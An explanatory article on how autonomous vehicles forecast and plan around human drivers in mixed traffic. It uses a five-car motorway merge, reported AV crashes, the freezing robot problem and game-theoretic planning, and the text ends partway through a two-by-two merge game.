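# How autonomous vehicles should model drivers they can predict but not control

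## What can an autonomous vehicle decide, and what can it only predict?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car, lorry or bus whose software does the driving. AVs on public roads work in mixed traffic, which means they share the road with human drivers and no common controller directs everyone. Mixed traffic will last for some time. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), which would still be a tiny share of the cars on American roads. In such traffic, the software controls only its own vehicle, and everybody around it acts of their own will (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023, *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*).

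What other people on the road do depends partly on what the AV does. If the AV moves towards a gap, the driver behind the gap may slow down, or speed up to close it. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) notes that an AV has such effects "whether the car is aware of it or not". So the software has to account for the AV's own next move when it predicts what others will do.

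Engineers usually divide the driving software into four parts, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes in the order they run. Perception turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects, with a position and speed for each, and marks out the drivable surface. Prediction forecasts where the objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces the AV's trajectory, meaning its positions and speeds over the same period, and control converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) finds that this modular design still predominates. Newer systems merge some or all of the steps but still control only the AV. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to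 self-driving* (2026). The system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses one component both to forecast other road users and to generate the car's trajectory, and a separate layer to check the result.

### A merge with five vehicles

In this example, every vehicle on a three-lane motorway travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The AV, A, is in the right lane, which is about to end, so it has to enter the middle lane. It is heading for the gap between B, ahead, and C, behind. D follows C, and E is in the left lane, slightly behind C. Humans drive all the cars except A, and each letter stands for both a car and its driver.

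In this example, every car is 5 m long. C's front bumper is 35 m behind B's rear bumper, and D's front bumper is 15 m behind C's rear bumper. E is one lane over, with its front bumper 10 m behind D's rear bumper and 35 m behind C's front bumper, which is under two seconds at this speed. If A enters the middle of the gap between B and C, it will have 15 m in front of it and 15 m behind, and C will go from following B by 1.75 seconds to following A by 0.75 seconds.

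A rule that takes the traffic from one moment to the next describes the motion of the whole group:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ a_t^A,\ a_t^B,\ a_t^C,\ a_t^D,\ a_t^E)$$

The state $s_t$ contains the position, heading and speed of all five vehicles at time $t$. Each action $a_t$ is one vehicle's steering and acceleration over the next fraction of a second, and $f$ is mostly the physics of moving cars. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-party version, with one robot and one human. *SHARP* (2021), whose example is an AV overtaking a human-driven car on a motorway, extends it to several people by stacking their actions together, but the computation required grows exponentially. Four human drivers who each choose once a second between braking, holding their speed and accelerating can produce $3^{20}$ combinations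 in five seconds, about 3.5 billion.

A chooses only one of the five actions in the equation. It controls that action because, barring ice or a fault, the wheels do what the software commands. It can only predict the other four, by assigning probabilities to what each driver may do. It cannot look up what C's driver is trying to achieve, or how much a short delay matters to them. Sagheb and colleagues account for this in their model, where each party has its own reward function (a formula that scores outcomes by how well they serve that party's aims) and neither has access to the other's.

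A influences C's driver through the state. A's action changes $s_{t+1}$, C's driver sees $s_{t+1}$ and acts, and that action changes $s_{t+2}$, to which A responds. Suppose C would make room with probability 0.8 if A indicated and moved to the edge of its lane, and with probability 0.5 if A stayed where it was. Indicating and moving over would raise the probability by 0.3, which is a substantial influence. But C would still not make room one time in five, so A needs a plan that works when that happens. A does not control C, because no choice of $a^A$ lets A choose $a^C$ itself.

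The literature does not always distinguish control from influence. Sagheb and colleagues call the combined system "underactuated", meaning that it has fewer controls than moving parts, and describe the robot as indirectly controlling the human's behaviour. A crane operator indirectly controls a hanging load in this way, by moving the trolley. But the load swings by the same physics every time, while a driver may not respond the same way twice. Sagheb and colleagues point out that after an AV has cut in several times, the driver behind may accelerate to keep it out. They also reserve "influence" for changes in human behaviour that help the robot with its task. That excludes a clumsy merge that makes C brake hard and helps nobody. A planner has to account for that effect too, so it is more useful to define influence as any change the AV causes in human behaviour.

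### Separate, joint and conditional forecasts

Let $y_C$ stand for C's trajectory over the planning horizon, which is how far into the future A forecasts and plans, typically several seconds. Let $x$ stand for what A has observed so far: the map and everyone's recent motion. The simplest approach forecasts each vehicle separately. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes the result as a product, which for the merge comes to

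$$p(y_B \mid x)\; p(y_C \mid x)\; p(y_D \mid x)\; p(y_E \mid x).$$

Each factor can depend on the neighbouring vehicles' past positions but not on their future ones. Multiplying the factors therefore treats the four futures as independent, which is false for C and D. Suppose C brakes with probability 0.5 and D brakes exactly when C does. Separate forecasts can correctly give each car a 0.5 probability of braking, but multiplying them gives a probability of 0.25 that C brakes and D drives into it. A may then change its plan to avoid a crash that cannot happen.

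A joint forecast is a distribution over all the trajectories together, $p(y_B, y_C, y_D, y_E \mid x)$, so it can give that impossible combination a probability of zero. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) treats joint forecasts as the more reliable input for planning because the trajectories fit one another and the model can learn how changes in one vehicle's behaviour go with changes in another's.

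What this joint forecast still lacks is A's own decision. A conditional forecast puts it in:

$$p(y_B, y_C, y_D, y_E \mid x,\ y_A = \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that A is considering. In terms of data, it describes what the other drivers did in recorded traffic when a vehicle in A's position moved along $\tau$. Leave the condition out and the forecast averages over whatever vehicles in A's position tended to do. Take the figures from before, and suppose that the recordings reproduce them and that half of the merging drivers edged over. The unconditional forecast then says that C makes room with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. That is too low if A edges over and too high if it stays put.

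*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get such a forecast from an existing joint model. Its predictor works in short steps, at each one drawing a small movement for every vehicle from probabilities that depend on all the movements so far. To predict how the others react to $\tau$, it replaces A's drawn movement at every step with the one that $\tau$ prescribes, so the other vehicles respond to the plan as it unfolds. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect from a traffic simulation that advances 0.2 seconds at a time. In the simulation, A follows its candidate plan and a model trained on recorded driving steers every other vehicle.

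No such forecast is exact. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested their driver model on recorded traffic at roundabouts, merges and junctions without signals, letting it drive every vehicle for ten seconds. The driving was plausible, and only 0.65% of vehicles collided, compared with about 10.6% under a simpler model that copied recorded actions. Yet after ten seconds the simulated vehicles were 13.6 m from the real ones' positions (a root-mean-square figure, which gives large misses extra weight), nearly as far as the 15 m that A has on either side. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because the recorded drivers may have merged where somebody was already making room for them.

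### Predict first, then plan

Many systems use a predict-then-plan design, in which the software forecasts the other vehicles first and then plans as if those forecasts did not depend on the AV. At the merge, for example, the predictor takes in the recent motion of B, C, D and E and returns their likely trajectories. The planner generates candidate trajectories for A, some entering ahead of C and others slowing to wait for another gap. It scores each one against the same forecasts for safety, comfort and progress, and passes the best to the controller. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new data.

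The planner cannot count in advance on C slowing down in response to A moving over, but repeated forecasting makes up for much of this. If C slows down for its own reasons, the next forecast will include a slower C and a growing gap, which A can take. *Driving is a Game* (2025) classifies such designs as "Human Leader" because the humans' motion comes first and the AV plans around it.

Engineers have good reasons to like this arrangement. When the car does something odd, they can trace the error to one module and repair or replace it without rebuilding the rest, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes. Ullrich and colleagues add that fixed interfaces let a safety team check each module on its own and update one without rechecking the entire system. A predictor is also easy to test on recordings, because they show what the other drivers did, and that record does not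 change with the AV's plan. The method is also fast because the predictor runs once per cycle, however many candidate plans the planner tries, whereas a conditional predictor has to run again for every plan. Distelzweig and colleagues designed INTERACT largely to reduce this repeated computation. They group plans by intent, such as an early or late merge, and run the predictor once per group, assuming that other drivers react more to the intent than to exactly how the AV carries it out.

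Forecasting other drivers as if they won't react to the AV works most of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, argue that in most driving tasks, such as keeping to a lane on a motorway, people respond to the road and hardly interact with anyone. When nobody would have reacted to the AV, leaving reactions out of the forecast doesn't make it less accurate. Simple forecasts have also done well on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from real driving logs. Distelzweig and colleagues report that, before their own system, the strongest planners there that reasoned about other vehicles at all assumed that each would continue at constant velocity.

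The problems with a modular design begin where one module passes its output to the next. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a perception module may pass on only a box and a label for each object, discarding context that would have helped the decision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that prediction modules may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well. The lack of feedback between the AV and other drivers is more serious for a merge, and *CoPlanner* (2025) identifies it as the drawback of the simpler engineering. Suppose the predictor forecasts that C will continue at 20 m/s, and A's safety rule requires 15 m in front and 20 m behind. The gap has only 30 m to spare after allowing for A's length, so the planner rejects every entry, even though C might well have slowed enough to provide the missing 5 m.

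Restoring the feedback between prediction and planning also has drawbacks. Ullrich and colleagues report that forecasts tend to make the AV more aggressive when they depend on its plan and more passive when they ignore it. Once prediction and planning depend on each other, checking each module separately is also not enough, because the AV can drive badly even when every value passed between them is within bounds.

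### How far the merge reaches

So far the example has needed only A, B and C. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition of interaction that seems to include no one else, since it requires two road users who may both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. A and C meet this definition, but A and E do not, because A intends to move into the middle lane and E is staying in the left one.

Suppose A now enters 15 m ahead of C, and C slows to 17 m/s to widen the gap. D, still doing 20 m/s, closes on C at 3 m/s and would cover the 15 m between them in five seconds. If D brakes, the disturbance stays in the middle lane and passes to whoever is behind. D could instead move left. If it has slowed to 18 m/s by then, it arrives less than 10 m in front of E, which is doing 20 m/s and has under five seconds to slow down. E's driver then brakes because of a merge two lanes away that they may never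 have noticed. The disturbance could also reach the left lane more directly if C moves left instead of braking, which is more likely with D so close behind.

E's position can in turn affect whether A gets its gap, even though the two cars never compete for the same stretch of road. If E draws level with D, D can no longer pull out and has to brake when C does. If C's driver sees in the mirror that D is close behind with nowhere to go, C has less freedom to slow down for A. Crosato and colleagues mention an even looser connection, in which a driver responds to the indicator of a vehicle ahead in another lane even when no conflict is likely. For example, E might slow down as soon as D's indicator starts to flash.

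Braking further ahead can also endanger A. Suppose a lorry brakes 240 m ahead of B, with five cars between them, and each driver reacts one second after the vehicle in front. B brakes six seconds after the lorry. Until then B holds a steady 20 m/s, and a forecast based on its recent motion will predict that it continues at that speed. If B then drops to 14 m/s while C is still doing 20 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 6 m every second, from 35 m to 17 m after three seconds. A, halfway through its lane change, has 12 m to divide between the space in front and behind.

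A cannot affect that lorry, so it can only predict what the lorry will do, which is hard. Sagheb and colleagues assume that the robot and the human can both observe the full state, but on a real motorway B may block the view of the road ahead. The lorry is also missing from the five-vehicle equation.

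## What goes wrong when a vehicle misjudges other drivers?

A forecast can also fail when the AV has detected the other vehicle, as happened in the Google, Cruise and Zoox crashes below. In those crashes, the software put too much probability on one thing the other driver might do. The opposite failure is to take so many possibilities seriously that no path looks safe, so the AV stops or never sets off. The usual fix for one failure tends to cause the other.

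### Counting on a bus to give way

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google was testing as an AV was preparing to turn right off El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way along the kerb, so it had to move left into the part of the lane that through traffic was using to pass cars waiting to turn. It let a few cars go by and then pulled out at 2 mph (0.9 m/s). Its front left corner hit the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph (6.7 m/s), as Valvur (2016) reports in *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*. Nobody was hurt.

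Before a Google self-driving car hit a bus, the car's software predicted that the bus would slow down. The test driver, who sat at the wheel ready to take over, saw the bus in the left mirror and expected the same, according to Google's accident report to the state, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley*. A human supervisor is a weak safeguard against this kind of error, because a person who shares the software's assumption sees no reason to step in.

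The bus driver kept going. Google guessed that the driver "assumed we were going to stay put", and the speeds make that easy to believe. In one second, a car pulling out at 0.9 m/s moves less than a metre, while the bus travelled almost seven. The Lexus's plan depended on influencing a driver who had hardly anything to react to.

The software wrongly predicted how the bus driver would respond to the Lexus. If it had assumed that the bus would hold its speed whatever the Lexus did, as the simplest predict-then-plan systems do, the Lexus would have waited. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. Bus drivers have a reason to yield less, since braking gently for standing passengers takes more distance. With a one-second reaction time, a car at 15 mph that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop. A bus at the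 same speed might brake at only 1.5 m/s², and would need about 22 m.

The repair lowers the predicted probability that a bus will yield, but a planner that pulls out whenever that probability is high enough will still sometimes pull out in front of a driver who doesn't yield.

### A speeding car in the right-turn lane

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had a crash on 3 June 2022 that involved its vehicle's forecast of where another driver was going. Cruise described the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). Manufacturers use this form to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, of a defect.

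The Cruise AV was making an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The AV's software predicted that this car would turn right into the same side street the AV was entering, where the two would meet nearly head-on. Cruise's "reflexive planner", a safety feature, braked hard, and the AV stopped in the junction. The other driver pulled out of the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the AV's right rear side.

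The software had assumed that a driver in a turning lane would turn. Most do, but this one was driving 15 mph over the speed limit, which is some evidence that they might not obey the lane markings either. The speed also made a turn less likely because the driver would have had to brake hard first. On a bend of 10 m radius, which is plausible for a city corner, turning at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², over three times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to lose about half their speed before turning, which takes about 15 m even under maximum braking. Cruise did not state in its account whether the car was still far enough away to do this.

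Cruise defended the decision to brake. It told NHTSA that the software had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. The argument is better than it may sound. If the AV stops, it risks a blow to the rear from a car that goes straight on. If it keeps moving, it risks a frontal crash with a car that turns. Let $p$ be the probability that the other car turns, and let the frontal crash be three times as harmful as the blow to the rear. Stopping is then the better choice whenever

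$$3p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.25.$$

So braking could make sense even if the AV was not at all sure of the right turn, and a bad result does not prove that the choice was bad. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the AV had only two options. According to Cruise's own analysis, the software it released a month later would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

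Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That is only partly reassuring. A single incident gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate, with the usual 95% interval running from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. Few of the 123,560 turns can have involved a car speeding towards the AV in the wrong lane. It would be more useful to know how often the AV coped when one did, but nobody has published that figure.

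The police report put most of the fault on the other driver. Cruise still suspended unprotected left turns and shrank its cars' operating area, then gradually brought the turns back after updating the software on all 80 affected vehicles. That seems to me the right engineering decision, whoever was at fault, because AVs will keep meeting drivers who speed and change their minds.

### A car edging out of a driveway

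Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a similar error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox identified a fault that arises when a car creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. If the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi then planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time once the car had stopped.

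Confidence is calibrated when events given a 90% probability happen nine times in ten. Miscalibration matters most when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a robotaxi will crash if it keeps to its path and the creeping car stops, and that a crash is 100 times as bad as slowing down early. Keeping to the path is then the better choice only if the chance of a stop is below 1%. Given a forecast of 0.5%, a planner that calculates correctly will keep the robotaxi on its path. But if drivers who creep like this actually stop one time in ten, the expected harm from continuing is ten times that from slowing down.

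A faster vehicle has less time to recover from a misjudgment. Braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph and 27 m from 40 mph. At 40 mph, it travels another 18 m for every second before it corrects a wrong forecast. This probably explains much of the threshold Zoox found in simulation.

A driver edging out of a driveway is usually looking for a chance to go, and usually stops because a vehicle is approaching. The robotaxi's own approach may well have caused the stop that its software failed to predict. The crude method of extrapolating the other vehicle's recent motion would have kept Google's Lexus out of trouble, but it would have made matters worse here, because it too would have predicted that the creeping car would enter the lane.

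Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it restarted those in areas where speeds stay below 40 mph, and by 17 April it had updated the software on all 270 vehicles.

### Lane changes into occupied lanes

The cases closest to the five-vehicle merge come from Avride. According to EVWire, the company spun off from the self-driving group of the Russian internet company Yandex in 2020. It has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. On 6 May 2026 the regulator opened an investigation (PE26003) into crashes in Dallas and Austin.

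NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case, describes AVs that changed lanes into nearby vehicles or into their path. Other AVs failed to slow for vehicles that were stopped, slow or entering the lane ahead, or hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. EVWire reports that one AV hit a van while changing lanes to get around a parked truck. Another AV clipped the open door of a parked pickup, which caused the only injury, a minor one; The Next Web also mentions a collision with a dumpster. Investigators watched video of every crash, and a human supervisor was in the driver's seat each time.

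The investigators wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". The two call for different repairs. A competent but assertive AV sees the van, expects it to give way and moves over. An AV that lacks competence may not have registered the van, or may have misjudged its speed. The dumpster can only belong with the second kind, since no amount of assertiveness makes a dumpster yield. (How much assertiveness is acceptable from an AV that does see the van is a separate question, and partly an ethical one.)

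Avride replied in August, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). The company acknowledged that its software could steer into an adjacent lane without yielding properly to a vehicle there, and attributed this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers" that the software might execute "with high confidence". It also maintained that three updates between January and March had already resolved the problem, and that the last of them had reached every vehicle by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. The recall covers 223 vehicles.

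Avride has not published what its software forecast in any of these crashes, so we can't tell from them whether the AVs were relying on other drivers to make room. The recall covers sideways movements but not the AVs' failures to slow down for something ahead, which are also under investigation. The crashes under investigation began in December, before the first update, and continued while Avride was rolling the updates out, so testing whether the updates worked would require a count of lane-change crashes since late April.

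The number of crashes differs between the two documents. The regulator counted 16 when it opened the case. Its list contains 18 report numbers, but three differ only in the final digit and are apparently versions of one report, which leaves 16. Avride writes that on 6 May the regulator cited 21 incidents from December 2025 to April 2026, which doesn't match the opening document. Avride also says that the regulator's request for information on 26 June concerned 21 incidents. The most likely explanation is that the list grew by five in the meantime and Avride applied the later figure to the earlier date. Neither party has explained the difference.

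Avride's updates limit sideways movement and block a lane change when the software identifies a potential conflict. Their effect at the merge depends on what counts as a conflict. C is 15 m behind the spot where A would enter, and D is close behind C. If the software treats any case where C might have to slow down as a potential conflict, A will never change lanes in traffic like this.

### Police cars that slow the traffic on purpose

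Sometimes a driver responds to an AV by deliberately blocking it. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the opening to stop it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes the attempt to pass as faster and more determined.

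Waymo has not disclosed what the car predicted. A model that treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles would have identified a usable gap without accounting for the officers' intent to close it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways five days later. A department spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the hazard came mainly from "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and that the traffic break had also contributed. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

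### How these incidents compare with human driving

Incidents like these are weak evidence of how often AVs crash. According to the company's figures in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo's vehicles on trips without a human driver have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles.

That difference is large enough to make it hard to argue that misjudging other drivers has made Waymo's vehicles more dangerous than human drivers. But the comparison doesn't isolate how well the vehicles forecast what other drivers will do. Software never drives drunk or looks at a phone, so an AV could forecast worse than a person and still crash less. The figures also cover only Waymo, and Avride's vehicles had supervisors on board.

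Crash rates are an even poorer guide to excess caution, because an AV that waits at the end of its lane hits nobody, though it may still cause trouble for the people behind. Valvur notes that before the bus crash, Google's test cars had been in nearly a dozen collisions, and in most of them another driver had rear-ended the Google car. Google did not consider its cars at fault in any of these. Legally that may be right, but a car that brakes where a human driver would have kept going is easier to run into, and the Cruise AV was also hit after it had stopped. The number of Google collisions doesn't rule out such braking as a cause.

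### The freezing robot problem

After an overconfident forecast causes a crash, the natural fix is to make the forecast less confident. The software then allows for a wider range of things each driver might do, and the planner keeps clear of them all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the result for robots that move through crowds of pedestrians. Once a crowd became dense enough, the planner classified every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stopped or made pointless detours, even though a workable path usually existed. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem.

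The merge shows how it comes about. Let A enter the middle of the gap between B and C and travel at 20 m/s, with 15 m of space in front and 15 m behind. The forecast has C continuing at 20 m/s, give or take a constant acceleration that the software does not know. If the standard deviation of that acceleration is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of C's position after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma t^2$. A 95% band extends about two standard deviations either way, so its half-width is

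$$w(t) = \sigma t^2.$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5 m/s², which is gentle by the standards of everyday driving, the band grows like this:

| Seconds ahead | 95% band for C's position | Space behind A if C is at the front of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 2 m | 13 m |
| 4 | ± 8 m | 7 m |
| 5 | ± 12.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 6 | ± 18 m | none: C overlaps A by 3 m |

A planner that requires 5 m of clear space anywhere within the band will accept this merge if it predicts four seconds ahead and reject it if it predicts five. The same applies to the space in front, since B might brake. The gap between C and D is worse. It is 15 m long, which leaves A only 5 m on each side, so any uncertainty reduces the clear space below the required 5 m.

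A therefore stays in its lane and slows down as the end approaches. Each second of waiting makes the merge harder. If A stops and later accelerates at 2 m/s², it takes ten seconds to reach 20 m/s and covers 100 m, while the traffic in the middle lane covers 200 m. Even with a perfect forecast, the next car would have to start 105 m behind A to be 5 m behind when A reaches that speed. Over ten seconds the band grows to 50 m either way, so the cautious planner would require 155 m of empty road, or nearly eight seconds at 20 m/s. In busy traffic such a gap may not appear for a long time.

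Part of the trouble is that the planner treats its plan as final, although A would observe C again a fraction of a second later and could drop back if C sped up. New observations do not solve the problem, because a planner that starts afresh each time with the same forecasts and the same rule keeps refusing.

### Why better forecasts of each driver do not cure it

It seems that a sharper forecast should help, and at first it does. The planner accepts the merge as long as $15 - \sigma t^2$ is at least 5, which means for

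$$t \le \sqrt{10/\sigma}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the limit is 4.5 seconds. Halving the uncertainty, which would take considerable engineering work, raises the limit to 6.3 seconds. Because of the square root, doubling the time the planner can look ahead requires forecasts that are four times as precise.

Another approach is to cap the band so it stops growing after a few seconds. Trautman and Krause tried a planner of this kind and found that it was still far too cautious. On a road, a cap would also discard real uncertainty, making the software's predictions overconfident, much like the Zoox software's prediction about a creeping car.

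Even perfect forecasts would not be enough in heavier traffic. Suppose every car in the middle lane follows the next at a distance of 20 m, and A needs 25 m, counting its own length. If the planner forecasts perfectly what each driver will do if A stays where it is, it will never find a gap that long. It therefore rejects every merge, just as a predict-then-plan system can reject the gap between B and C, although here the forecasts are certain.

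Human drivers can merge into such traffic every day because the driver behind eases off when someone starts to move over, which opens a gap during the merge. A forecast of C that leaves out A's move cannot include that gap, however accurate it is about C. Trautman and Krause drew the same conclusion from crowds. The root problem was forecasting each person separately, not the quality or uncertainty of the individual forecasts. People get through a crowd by making room for one another, and a planner that uses separate forecasts cannot account for this.

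Their remedy was a joint forecast with the robot in it. For A and C, it has the form

$$p(y_A, y_C \mid x) \propto \psi(y_A, y_C)\; p(y_A \mid x)\; p(y_C \mid x).$$

The last two factors are separate forecasts of where each would like to go. $\psi$ is near zero for pairs of trajectories that bring the two close together and near one for pairs that keep them apart. The robot then follows its own trajectory from the most probable pair. Trautman and Krause tested this on recordings of pedestrians outside a building, with the robot replacing one of them. Its paths were about as good as the real person's or better. However, the recorded pedestrians had already made room for that person and could not react to a robot that took a different path.

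A small calculation shows how strong the factor $\psi$ is, and what it takes for granted. Say that the separate forecast gives C a probability of 0.3 of easing off and 0.7 of holding its speed. Let $\psi$ be 1 if A enters and C eases off, and 0.05 if A enters and C holds its speed. Given that A enters, the probability that C eases off is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.90.$$

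The probability that C will yield has risen from 0.3 to 0.9 without any new information about C's driver. The whole increase comes from the assumption that people avoid collisions. That assumption is mostly true, and it lets A leave its lane. But it holds only for a driver who has noticed A, can slow down in time and does not expect A to give way. The same formula would have assigned the bus in Mountain View a very high probability of yielding.

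To merge without freezing, A needs to estimate how this particular driver will respond to its move. One way to do this is to treat the merge as a game and work out C's best reply to each move A could make.

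## What happens if the vehicle plans on a driver's response?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on what the others choose. The merge is a game because A does better to move over if C makes room, and C does better to keep its speed if A stays out. Sadigh and colleagues built a planner around this dependence in 2016, and *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the method in full.

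### Working out the driver's best reply

The planner needs a formula for what C's driver wants. Sadigh uses a reward function with five weighted terms, which cover the edges of the road, the middle of the lane, speed, heading and distance from the AV. Sadigh set the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward that best explains it. The technique models a trajectory's probability as proportional to $e^R$, where $R$ is its reward, and searches for the weights that make the recorded driving as probable as possible. All the recordings came from one person, who drove in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes and didn't react to the person's driving.

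Let $u_A$ and $u_C$ be the steering and acceleration that A and C apply over the planning horizon, and let $s$ be the current state. C's best reply to a plan of A's is whichever $u_C$ gives C the highest reward:

$$u_C^*(u_A) = \arg\max_{u_C} R_C(s, u_A, u_C)$$

A then picks the plan that gives A the highest reward once C has replied:

$$u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(s, u_A, u_C^*(u_A)\big)$$

The optimisation is nested, because each candidate plan for A poses a new optimisation problem for C. The planner starts from a rough plan and improves it in small steps, so it has to know how $R_A$ changes when $u_A$ changes slightly:

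$$\frac{dR_A}{du_A} = \frac{\partial R_A}{\partial u_A} + \frac{\partial R_A}{\partial u_C}\,\frac{\partial u_C^*}{\partial u_A}$$

The first term is the direct effect of A's plan on A's reward. The rest is the effect that goes through C, which a predict-then-plan system leaves out. To calculate how C's reply shifts, Sadigh uses the fact that a small change in $u_C$ no longer improves $R_C$ once C has found the best reply. The slope is zero there and has to stay zero as $u_A$ changes, which gives

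$$\frac{\partial u_C^*}{\partial u_A} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_C}{\partial u_C^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_C}{\partial u_C\, \partial u_A}.$$

For a simple case, let $u$ be how far A has moved over, from 0 to 1, and let $v$ be how much C slows down in m/s. Say that C's reward is

$$R_C = -v^2 - 2(3u - v)^2,$$

so that C's driver dislikes losing speed, and also dislikes departing from the $3u$ m/s of slowing that A's position calls for. The second derivatives are −6 and 12, and C slows by 2 m/s if A moves all the way over. Now change the weight on the second term from 2 to 0.5, which might suit a driver looking at a phone. The derivatives become −3 and 3, and C slows by only 1 m/s. The 2016 planner cannot tell these two drivers apart, because it uses the same weights for everybody. (Sadigh later had the AV estimate during the encounter whether a driver was attentive.)

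A carries out only the first step of its plan and then repeats the whole calculation from the new state.

Sadigh considered solving the full game, in which each side tries to influence the other without knowing the other's reward. That takes far too much computation, and Sadigh adds that people don't solve games in everyday tasks "when they are not playing chess". In the simpler version, one party commits to an action and the other then responds as best it can. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of the work, calls this a leader-follower game. The driver in the model knows A's plan for the whole horizon and treats it as fixed. Sadigh argues that over a short horizon people can tell what a car is about to do, but concedes that the model would fail in adversarial encounters.

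The drawback of this simplification is that the planner treats A's influence over C as control. Once C's actions are a function of A's plan, A can choose for C any action that function can produce.

### Ten people in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car they saw from above on a screen. In the control condition, the AV's reward covered only ordinary driving, such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, the reward also included a term for an effect on the human driver: slowing down, moving to the left or right, or crossing a junction first. Nobody programmed the manoeuvres that resulted. The AV merged in front of people to slow them down, straddled two of the three lanes to move them sideways, and backed up slightly to get them to cross the junction first.

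On average, the human drivers responded in the intended way, though not exactly as a simulated driver who followed the model would. The squared speed of their cars was lower when the AV aimed to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54), the cars moved further to the side that the AV's reward favoured (F(2, 227) = 55.58), and more drivers crossed first when the reward favoured it (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41). Each of these statistics would be around 1 if the AV's reward had made no difference.

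So an AV can influence drivers without a perfect model of them, at least in a simulator, where drivers risk no injury. Designers of a planner that relies on this influence also need to know how often it fails, which they can't determine from differences between averages.

### The merge as a two-by-two game

How much a failure matters depends on the payoffs. In a simplified merge with one choice per car, A either pushes into the gap or waits, and C either yields or holds its speed. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and C's second.

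| | C yields | C holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | 4, 2 | −20, −20 |
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

If A pushes and C yields, A completes its merge and C loses a little time. If A pushes and C holds, they collide. If A waits and C holds, A stays in its lane and C continues undisturbed. If A waits and C yields, C slows down for nothing, though A is slightly better placed for another attempt.

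An AV that plans as the leader works out C's best reply to each move. If A pushes, C gets 2 by yielding and −20 by holding, so C yields and A gets 4. If A waits, C gets 3 by holding and 1 by yielding, so C holds and A gets 0. A therefore pushes every time it plays this game. It would still push if its collision payoff were −200 instead of −20, because its model predicts that C always yields when A pushes.

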